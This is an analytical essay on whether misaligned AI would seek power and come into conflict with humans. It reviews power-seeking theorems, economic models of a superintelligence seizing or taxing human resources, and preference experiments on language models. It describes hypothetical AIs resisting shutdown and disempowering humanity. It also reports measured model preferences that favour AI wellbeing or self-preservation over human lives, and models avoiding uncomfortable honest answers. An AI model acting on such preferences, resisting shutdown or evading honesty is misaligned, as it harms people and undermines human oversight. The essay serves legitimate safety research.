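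Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans, who may work in teams and use simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, objects that there is no reason evolution in the African savannah would have made human brains as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability has never depended on biology alone. They claim that elections are so hard to predict that well-trained teams with simple tools can already achieve nearly all the accuracy possible.

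The prediction about persuasion matters more for the competence premise. In the illustration above, an AI with only twice the humans' effectiveness could win if it brought enough people over to its side. Winning them over will be far harder if AI never becomes much more persuasive than a skilled human. Even then, some people would respond to bribes, threats, or real offers of help to their side in an existing dispute.

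Slow adoption gives people some protection from AI that they install themselves, but less from AI that breaks into their systems, because an AI that steals a password doesn't have to wait for a law firm to change its procedures. Defenders can use AI too, so the attacker won't necessarily win. But an organisation that takes decades to replace its computers may also be slow to fix their security flaws.

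AI systems could also gain power because people give it to them. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that when machines replaced human muscle, people moved to work that depended on their brains. It asks what will be left for them to do when machines replace their brains as well. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will supervise. But a supervisor who can't understand a decision, or would lose too much by rejecting it, has little power over it. Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, worries that AI advisers and employees could come to make most important business, government and military decisions, while humans do little more than rubber-stamp them. If those systems turned out to have goals of their own, they could take control very easily.

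Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to have ruled out such a world permanently. They say parts of their framework may eventually need revising, but that it is too early to know how. They compare our position to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could have usefully prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

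## When different goals and superior ability lead to conflict

A superintelligence could have different goals from ours and greater ability, yet have no reason to harm anyone. Similarly, a billionaire could outbid the residents of a small town for every house in it, but few billionaires would want the houses.

An agent might harm people because it wants the energy, land or materials they depend on, or because they might switch it off. Even then, it would have reason to attack only if it expected to gain more than it would by leaving them alone or trading with them. An agent that cared slightly about humans might spare them, so conflict is more likely with one that doesn't care about them at all.

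### Goals that many agents would share

In 2008 Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom, who quotes the definition, accepts the idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the system might have to resist. He says people don't normally have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though most have a good reason to do it.

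Bostrom lists five things that would help almost any agent: survival, keeping its present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He also gives exceptions. Software that can copy itself and move between machines might not need to protect any particular machine, as long as something with the same goal carried on. It might even change its goal if others would only make deals with an agent visibly committed to keeping its promises. Reasoning also takes resources, so an agent may be better off with less of it when it has little use for it. For example, a sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after it attaches itself to a rock and no longer has to swim.

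Resources matter most for conflict with humans, and Bostrom thinks that even an AI with modest goals could use a lot of them. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check that it had counted correctly. Each check would achieve less than the one before, but the AI would keep checking if it had nothing better to do and checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about. An agent that cared only about one small region of space could use the rest of the universe to build defences around it.

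This reasoning depends on resources being easy to acquire. Bostrom accepts that an agent without advanced technology, or with rivals as powerful as itself, might not find expansion worthwhile, and he says nobody fully understands how rivals would affect the argument. He also warns against relying on an AI's good behaviour. An AI whose goal is to calculate pi might help people for years because doing so gets it more digits, then destroy them as soon as it expected that to produce more digits.

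Some philosophers doubt particular items on the list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that a rational agent has to protect its final goals. An AI can pursue paperclips while it wants them, and once it stops wanting them, it no longer has a goal that it is failing to pursue. So it need not be irrational at any time. This argument seems inadequate if the AI can foresee the change, since Häggström's paperclip maximiser has a reason beforehand to avoid it.

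The idea of helping with a goal is also somewhat vague. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. We might say that something promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but then we have to decide what to compare it with. You are more likely to cross the sea if you steal a boat than if you stay on the beach, but buying a ticket might make it more likely still.

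### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove that agents tend to seek power. It describes the world as a set of states, each with a numerical reward. The agent moves between states by choosing from the actions available in each one. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less a reward is worth if it comes one step later. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 at the next step is worth 9 now. An optimal agent chooses the actions that give it the largest total discounted reward.

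In their small example, the agent makes one irreversible choice between shutting down, entering the left room, and entering the right room. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through once, and two further places. In the right room, it can stay in either place or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower place, but if it visits the upper place, it must go back down at the next step.

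Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get reward from there, across a range of reward functions that it might have:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V* is the largest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward of *s* itself, because the agent can't affect where it already is. The factor at the front converts the total into an average reward per step.

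If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, being shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Either place in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two. The lower place in the left room has a power between these, which falls to 7/12 for an extremely patient agent because the agent can't stay in the upper place when it would prefer to.

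These figures depend on the assumption about rewards. If we assumed that the only reward was in the shutdown state, shutting down would give the agent the most power. So Turner and colleagues take any reward function and ask what happens if we rearrange its rewards among the states. Suppose that the agent cares about its average reward in the long run, and that of the five places where it could end up, one has a reward of 3, another has a reward of 2, and the rest have nothing. There are 20 ways to arrange these rewards:

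| Where the reward of 3 is | Arrangements | Best to shut down | Best to go left | Best to go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown state | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Left room, lower place | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Left room, upper place | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right room, either place | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

When the reward of 3 is in the upper place on the left, the agent can collect it only every other step. If the lower place has no reward, the agent averages 1.5 per step there and does better by collecting a steady 2 elsewhere.

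Going right is best in half of the arrangements, and avoiding shutdown is best in three-quarters. Roughly, the general theorem is that if the options in one direction include a copy of the options in another, then at least as many arrangements of any given rewards favour the direction with more options as favour the other. A copy must have the same pattern of options, but its states can have different names.

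In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli prove that in a small environment like this one, at least three-quarters of the ways to rearrange any reward function make it best for a far-sighted agent to avoid shutdown. In the example, the agent can stay forever in the shutdown state or in any of three others, so only a quarter of the arrangements give shutdown the highest of their four rewards. The fraction that favors shutdown could be much smaller in a bigger world. They suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man, the video-game character, to die immediately.

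So far no one is harmed, since the agent is alone in its two rooms. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around, but they don't prove it.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that people who argue for catastrophe move between three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would be useful to agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that such agents would pursue power, and a much stronger one is that they would pursue it until humanity was permanently disempowered. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to get his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want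 to rule the world, and he thinks this isn't only because they expect to fail.

Thorstad rejects the objection that an AI with the wrong goals would lack his scruples about disempowering humanity, because an AI can be misaligned to a much smaller degree. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but presumably not dangerous. To be willing to disempower humanity, an AI would have to give far too little weight to our disempowerment, or want something else so much that getting enough of it would outweigh any harm.

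Thorstad doesn't think known failures of training come close to this kind of conflict. Researchers once tried to get a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the top of the red brick, and it learned to stand the red brick on its end. But that was a very simple system. Russell gives a more alarming example, in which a superintelligence gives everybody tumours because that is the quickest way to find a cure for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would do this. It answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

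The answer shows that the model understands what people mean by curing cancer, but again not what an AI with real power would want. But Thorstad's distinction between the claims doesn't depend on the example. Anyone who argues for catastrophe still has to explain why an AI would want power so much that it would accept such terrible harm to people, rather than just wanting some power.

Thorstad doesn't think the theorem can provide this explanation. The ability to achieve a range of goals would also help an agent that wanted to save the whales or benefit humanity. He thinks the theorem at most supports the claim that an AI already trying to disempower humanity would resist shutdown. That helps explain why we might not be able to stop it, but not why it would try to disempower humanity.

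He also questions the theorem's method of counting. Suppose that the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each one, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 96 states and the two rooms have four between them, a reward placed in one of the 100 states at random will be in Dreamland 96% of the time. By the reasoning that led us to expect agents to avoid shutdown, we should now expect most of them to go to Dreamland and stay there, which would give us a very easy way to make AI safe.

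One could object that a sensible agent would treat all the states in Dreamland as a single state, because they are much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this, but points out that it undermines the original argument too. If splitting shutdown into 96 similar states doesn't change what the agent will do, we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown was only one state. Counting arguments about an AI's goals have the same problem.

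Thorstad's last objection is that we can't tell how likely an agent is to do harm by counting the arrangements of its values that would lead it to do so. Suppose he could either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If we swap the values, he prefers to rob her. If we add the options of blackmailing her (−150) and murdering her (−500), there are 24 ways to arrange the four values, and only six make helping her the best choice. But his upbringing and his ability to learn right from wrong made him very unlikely to have any of the other 18, and thinking of more crimes he could commit doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He says the same reasoning applies to a superintelligence.

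The comparison assumes that training shapes an AI somewhat as upbringing shapes a person, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Whether they are right depends on what happens in training, which the theorem doesn't model. The theorem is more useful as a warning that if training leaves an AI's attitude to human welfare more or less to chance, we shouldn't assume the AI will let us switch it off.

### What agents with random goals would do

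In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and asks what an ideally rational agent, whom he calls Sia, would do with them. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because trying would take too much of his time and would probably fail. If all Sia wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, collecting resources or improving her mind would only delay the delivery.

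Some people reply that a superintelligence could gain power with very little sacrifice. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the superintelligence wants, and we are supposed to know nothing about that. For example, an agent that loves calculating pi might dislike interrupting its calculations to take over the world.

In Gallow's model, we have no reason to expect Sia to like any possible world more than any other. If she has a one-off choice between two acts with different expected results, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, he finds that she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An act with uncertain results mixes outcomes she likes with ones she doesn't, so it tends towards the middle of her ranking and is less often at the top. In one example with three acts, her probabilities of choosing each are 38%,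 33% and 29%.

When Sia makes a series of choices, Gallow finds two more biases, one towards keeping her present desires and one towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds none towards survival, improving her own mind, or acquiring resources. Having more choices later need not mean having more power in the ordinary sense. As Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might even reduce Sia's choices, by leaving her fewer agents to interact with.

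Gallow concludes that instrumental rationality gives weak support at best to the view that catastrophe is likely by default. But his results aren't very comforting if Sia's desires are random. He proves that in a one-off choice between *n* acts, she will choose any given act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If destroying humanity is one of three acts, the chance that she does it is at least 25%. If it is one of ten, the minimum is about 0.2%. We shouldn't treat either number as a forecast, because both depend on how finely we divide Sia's options.

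Tarsney (2025) finds more truth in the idea of convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one situation lets the agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the situation extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival usually seems to be like this, because an agent that survives could always do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had died. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power may also be like this, though he admits it's an idealisation to assume that they help with every goal.

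Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, while Gallow's can also care about how they reach them, so an agent that hated seeking power might turn it down even when it would be useful. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no more reason to expect it to hate power for its own sake than to love it. So he expects that power's usefulness may still make agents more likely, overall, to seek it.

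The more important limitation is that most real choices make some things possible and rule out others, so neither option gives the agent strictly more power. Suppose that there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has to choose between two positions. In one, it can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine with 1/12 each. Tarsney considers two kinds of agent:

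| | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | Chance of a good outcome if it can make one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (likes all outcomes but one) | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please (likes only one outcome) | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The two kinds of agent make opposite choices, so if we don't know which kind we are dealing with, we can't say which position is more powerful in a way that predicts its choice. Tarsney proves that every way of ranking all situations by power has this problem.

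The problem matters much less if an agent has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent in his model would find this tempting, unless the alternative was already very good or the attempt was too risky. In a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for total control and seeking power means giving up a quiet life, we can infer much less from convergence. So an agent's competence affects whether a conflict would start, as well as who would win it.

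An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza together who would each go along with any topping another suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves the question of when an agent would have a reason to disempower others to future work. A conflict between humans who want to keep the ability to turn off an AI and an AI that doesn't want them to have it seems a fairly clear example.

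### When taking less pays more

Even an AI that wants everything people own may not want to take it all at once. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, so the AI can either buy it or steal it. Thompson works out what the AI would do as he gradually takes away the humans' defences.

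If humans can punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity, the AI will buy zinc instead of stealing it as long as it believes they will carry out the threat. They will do so if they lose less by punishing the theft than they lose from the theft itself. If they lose 10 from a theft and would lose 4 by punishing it, they punish. If they would lose 15 by punishing it, they put up with the theft, and the AI steals because it knows they won't punish it.

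Suppose next that the AI is too strong for anyone to punish, but equally strong rival AIs rob people less. People can then move some of their mines to a rival's territory. A patient AI will take less than it could, so that people keep their mines in its territory.

If there is only one AI and humans have nowhere else to go, they depend on its stake in what they produce, which Thompson calls its "encompassing interest." He takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why a secure autocrat might tax people moderately instead of robbing them. People who lose everything this year have little reason to mine zinc next year.

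Suppose that the AI can seize 100 units of zinc now, after which people stop producing any, or take 40 units in every period for ever. Let δ be its discount factor, which is how much a unit in the next period is worth to it compared with a unit now. The value of taking 40 each time is

40 + 40δ + 40δ² + … = 40 ÷ (1 − δ).

This equals 100 when δ is 0.6, so the AI prefers to tax people if its discount factor is above 0.6. If people would still produce 20 units in each later period after being robbed, and the AI could take those too, then robbing them is less costly to the AI. In general, if *S* is what the AI gets by seizing everything, *s* is what it gets in each later period, and *T* is the tax, it prefers taxing when

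δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *s* = 20, the AI has to be more patient, with a discount factor of at least 0.75.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything and doesn't care what happens to people afterwards. He thinks people could still protect themselves by producing only enough zinc for their own needs, which would leave hardly anything to steal. To get more, the AI would have to pay in advance. If leaving people alone is worth 5 to it and trading with them is worth 10, it will pay as long as it values a unit of zinc delivered later at least half as much as a unit now.

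Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can back itself up. He also warns that some safety proposals could backfire. Several researchers have suggested building AIs that care only about the short term, since such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson thinks a powerful AI of this sort would be more likely to take everything immediately.

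A patient AI might provide people with food, education and medical care out of self-interest, as a calculating slave-owner would. Thompson accepts this comparison and argues only that self-interest would prevent needless cruelty. People under such an AI would still have lost control of their future, which is enough for the conflict step.

His bleakest case also leaves out threats. An AI strong enough to take whatever it wanted could presumably threaten people into mining more zinc, and would not need to pay them in advance.

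### Whether people would stay worth keeping

People have something to bargain with only if they produce something that the AI can't get more cheaply without them. Thompson argues that they will, because of comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than humans at mining zinc, its time might be better spent on other things, such as designing spacecraft.

Suppose, for example, that in an hour the AI can either do engineering worth 1,000 units to it or mine 10 kilograms of zinc. It then gives up 100 units of engineering for each kilogram it mines. A human can mine only one kilogram in an hour, but the AI still gains by getting that kilogram from the human in exchange for anything worth less than 100 units to it.

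This shows that the AI would rather trade with the human than mine the zinc itself if the human keeps what he needs to live, but not that the AI would let him keep it. Suppose the energy and materials that support the human for an hour could instead run another copy of the AI for half an hour. They would then be worth 500 units to the AI, five times as much as the zinc. The AI would gain by letting the human keep them only if they could run a copy for less than six minutes. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that one human might use as much energy as 120 digital minds suggests that they could easily run one for longer.

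The AI's patience doesn't help people here, and can make things worse. The AI in the earlier example can take 40 units of zinc in every period or seize 100 now. Suppose that after seizing everything, it could also replace people with machines that would use the same resources and produce 200 units per period, starting ten periods later.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing people for ever | Value of seizing everything and building machines |
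|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 133 | 119 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 797 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 18,188 |

People are safe only if the AI is patient enough to tax them instead of robbing them, but not so patient that it gets rid of them and waits for machines to replace them. If the machines could produce only 30 units in each period, less than the tax, patience would protect people again, as Thompson says. So his optimism depends on how much machines will be able to produce with the resources that people use.

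Horses were in a similar position when tractors arrived. They could still pull ploughs, and a farmer who already had a horse might keep using it, but it needed land for its feed even when it wasn't working. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from over 20 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960. The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike horses, can own property and go on strike. In Thompson's harder cases, though, they can't protect their property, and striking gives them no leverage over those who don't need their work.

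Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could perhaps pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could pay with if it has no use for anything they can offer. An AI that doesn't need human labour may also still want the land and energy that people use.

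People probably have the most to offer early on, while AI systems still depend on them to run power stations and make computer chips. Even an AI with no concern for people would then have good reason to cooperate with them, but also to build up whatever it needed to manage without them.

### Legal rights as a way out of mutual attack

People who think an AI may be dangerous also have a strong reason to shut it down before it attacks, and the AI may know this. An AI that people can delete, retrain or make work without pay has more to gain from taking power than one with some acceptable way to pursue its goals.

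The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that this would put humans and misaligned AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. The numbers below are an illustration, with the humans' payoff first:

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
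|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI leaves humans alone, they get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. They think that a right not to be harmed needlessly, like the legal protection some animals have, would have little effect. Economic rights would matter more, in their view, because humans and AI systems could then make many small deals over a long time and come to gain more from trade than either could from war. If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 8 for each side, neither would want to attack a peaceful partner for a payoff of 5.

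This makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the new game, a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting than by doing nothing, so mistrust could lead both to war. Each side would need some reason to believe that the other will keep the peace. Humans may struggle to find one if they can't tell what an AI wants, and the AI might be equally unsure whether a future government would respect its rights.

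The proposal also depends on the two sides staying roughly balanced. If the AI became so strong that a successful attack was worth 20 to it, a peace worth 8 would no longer deter it. A court can make a company pay damages because the police will enforce its order, but police could hardly enforce one against a much stronger superintelligence. And if machines did everything better and more cheaply than people, the gains from trading with us would shrink, as they do in Thompson's model.

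Rights could even speed up this change. AI systems might not be able to own property, which Grace listed among the obstacles to their gaining power. An AI with property rights could legally buy power stations and chip factories, and would then need people less. Governments might respond by taxing AI systems heavily or limiting what they can own, but each of these measures would also make peace less valuable to the AI.

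## Experiments on what AI systems prefer

The arguments about training lead to different predictions about how trained systems will choose. If Heylighen is right that language models absorb people's values along with their knowledge, a model should mostly choose as a decent person would. If training leaves a model with strange goals of its own, some of those goals might show in its choices. In recent years, researchers have tested these predictions by offering language models choices and recording what they pick.

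### A utility function for a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled descriptions of 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options in case a model tended to answer "A" regardless of the outcomes.

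They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the answers. In their formula, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for a model that doesn't always answer in the same way. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] ÷ √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If *x* is ahead by 1 and the variances add up to 1, it picks *x* 84% of the time.

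No set of numbers fits a model's choices well if they are circular, as when it prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10, and $10 to a kayak. A model that chose at random between each pair would be circular in a quarter of all groups of three. For the largest models the figure was below 1%, and the fitted utilities predicted choices better as models got larger. Larger models also tended to value a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

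This is evidence for the four-step argument's unstated assumption that there will be an agent with a ranking of outcomes. At least in experiments, larger models come closer to having such a ranking. Much of it also matches what most people would hope for, since it places saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above being in debt.

Some of the details are less reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues worked out how many units of one good a model would exchange for another, by fitting the curve

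*U*(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

to its utility for *N* units of each. On this measure GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. If this is a real preference, GPT-4o satisfies the value premise in a fairly unpleasant way.

But an exchange rate doesn't tell us how strong the preference behind it is. Suppose that *a* is the same for both countries and that the variances add up to 1. For ten American lives to equal one Japanese life, the gap in utility between one life and one life has to be *a* × ln(10), or about 2.3*a*. The same rate of ten to one then fits very different behaviour:

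| Slope of the curve (*a*) | Gap in utility | How often the model picks one Japanese life over one American life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 68% |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 55% |

These slopes are invented. In the last row, the model's choices barely depend on nationality, but the exchange rate is extreme because they also barely depend on how many people it saves.

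We can't take the curve's logarithmic shape literally, because the method infers utilities from how reliably a model picks the better of two options. If a model finds it harder to tell 1,000 lives from 1,100 than to tell 10 from 110, its curve will flatten even if it values every life equally. If the shape did reflect the model's values, it would be good news, because logarithms have diminishing returns. An AI that valued people a tenth as much as its own aim, with a logarithmic curve for each, would give people about 9 units out of 100, compared with 1 in the earlier example with square roots.

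### Asking in a different way

A weakness of forced choices is that a model can't choose "no preference" as an answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries on two scales. On a four-point scale, it had to lean one way or the other, and it favoured some countries, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. A five-point scale had "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair, so all 11 countries got the same score.

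*Utility Engineering* already partly answers this objection. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes pick the same letter regardless of the order of the options, and they argue that models forced to choose express indifference this way. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict the model's other choices much better. So a forced choice doesn't by itself create a preference for Japan. Khan and colleagues also compared each pair in both orders, and still found a hierarchy with their four-point scale.

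I don't think the neutral answers show whether GPT-4o is impartial or secretly biased, because developers train models to say that all lives are equal. GPT-4o might still consistently favour some lives when it has to choose, or it might choose at random. To find out which, we would need to see it allocate something, such as hospital places, without drawing its attention to nationality. Khan and colleagues tested only lives in different countries, so the finding about the AI's own wellbeing needs a separate check.

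Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered by translating the questions into other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and placing the questions inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it barely changed. The task a model is doing seems to matter more than the wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) compared the choices five models made while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script with choices made without a writing task.

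The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. Exchange rates were much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. A shift of that size could change a rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life to four or twenty-five, which would alter the size of the bias but not its direction. But for one pair in twenty, the highest rate was about 38 or more times the lowest.

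Some of the least stable rankings concerned human life and the AI's own preservation, the topics that matter most for the value premise. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of the seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing the video diary, and in none in the other three settings. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the reader expected.

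*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) compares five methods of asking the same models about the same 15 outcomes. The outcomes were ones that might matter to an AI, including shutdown, loss of memory between conversations and freedom to leave a distressing exchange. The methods included forced choices, direct questions about exchange rates, and asking a model to predict its own next choice. About 88% of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the method. Hung estimates that a study would need about 38 methods to get a reliable profile of a model's preferences.

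This is a single-author paper from a short research event, and three of its eight models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers for their results to count. Its main figures, 88% and 12%, are easy to misread because they cover only differences between models and leave out anything all the models agree on. If every model ranked shutdown equally low under every method, neither figure would reflect it. We should therefore be suspicious of headlines about what a particular model wants, but less suspicious of a ranking that keeps turning up across models and methods, such as lives above money.

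### Pain, pleasure and tedium

The value premise is partly about pleasure, and one group of experiments tests how pleasure and pain affect a model's choices. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues told nine models to get as many points as possible in a game. The models could choose 1, 2 or 3 and would get that many points, but the instructions said that choosing 3 would also cause a moment of pain, with an intensity between 1 and 10.

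Without the pain, every model chose 3 every time. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ kept choosing 3 while the pain was mild and mostly switched once it passed some threshold. Each extra step on the pain scale multiplied the odds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose 3 by 0.06, so if it had been choosing 3 in 91% of games, one more step would reduce that to about 38%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however slight it was. When the scale used words instead of numbers, Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but, oddly, went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating".

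In a second game, choosing 2 brought pleasure. GPT-4o gave up a point if the pleasure was great enough, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose the points over the pleasure.

Keeling and colleagues delivered no pain or pleasure, and they don't claim that the models felt anything. They think the results suggest that some models have a detailed picture of how such feelings motivate people. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) followed this up and found that changing certain patterns of activity inside a model made it more or less likely to avoid pain or seek pleasure. That makes it harder to say that words about pain and pleasure have no effect on the model's decisions. But the paper notes that learned associations between words could have the same effect without the model experiencing anything.

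The pleasure in these games was also supposed to be the model's own. A model that would give up anything for its own pleasure might be an early form of hedonium maker, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's indifference to its own pleasure doesn't show whether it would look after ours. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a newer study with the same limitation. In it, Ren and colleagues measured how good or bad different conversations were for a model, from creative collaboration to attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. They found a zero point on their scale that separated good conversations from bad ones, but took no position on whether the models were conscious.

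In all these experiments, the models didn't have to live with the outcomes they chose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) required 20 models to start on whichever task they chose. The models chose between shorter and longer versions of a task, between pairs of questions from the website Quora, and between pieces of professional work. The paper's co-authors include Salib and Goldstein, who proposed economic rights for AI.

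The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They preferred well-written questions and questions from people in distress. Their favourite questions let them write what they had written when the researchers told them to write about anything they liked.

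The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. An unwelcome answer lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. If two questions were otherwise alike, a model would therefore choose the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. A high risk of causing harm lowered a question's rating by only 120 points, so a model would choose the riskier question about a third of the time.

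None of these preferences is sinister, but the dislike of uncomfortable truths is a small, real example of the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Developers reward a model for answers that people like, and people usually like answers that help them. But someone who needs to hear that her business plan won't work may dislike the answer that would help her. Wang and colleagues doubt that training objectives explain several of the other preferences, since developers often reward models for tedious work and have no obvious reason to make them dislike professional tasks in real estate.

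### Whether preferences affect behaviour

If a model's ranking of outcomes works like a person's, the model should try harder when success would bring about something it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues did, using outcomes such as saving lives in various countries. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting.

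Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They framed each task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked that outcome high in half the cases and low in the other half. A panel of other models compared the results without knowing which outcome each piece of work was meant to fund.

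| What differed between the two versions | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, instead of one it ranked low | 51% |
| An instruction to make a great effort, instead of no such instruction | 77% |
| Telling the model that it was "world-class", instead of "skilled" | 61% |
| A harmful cause, instead of no cause | 41% |

The models did better work when told to, so they were evidently capable of it, but the prospect of an outcome they had ranked high made no detectable difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motives that affect behaviour elsewhere.

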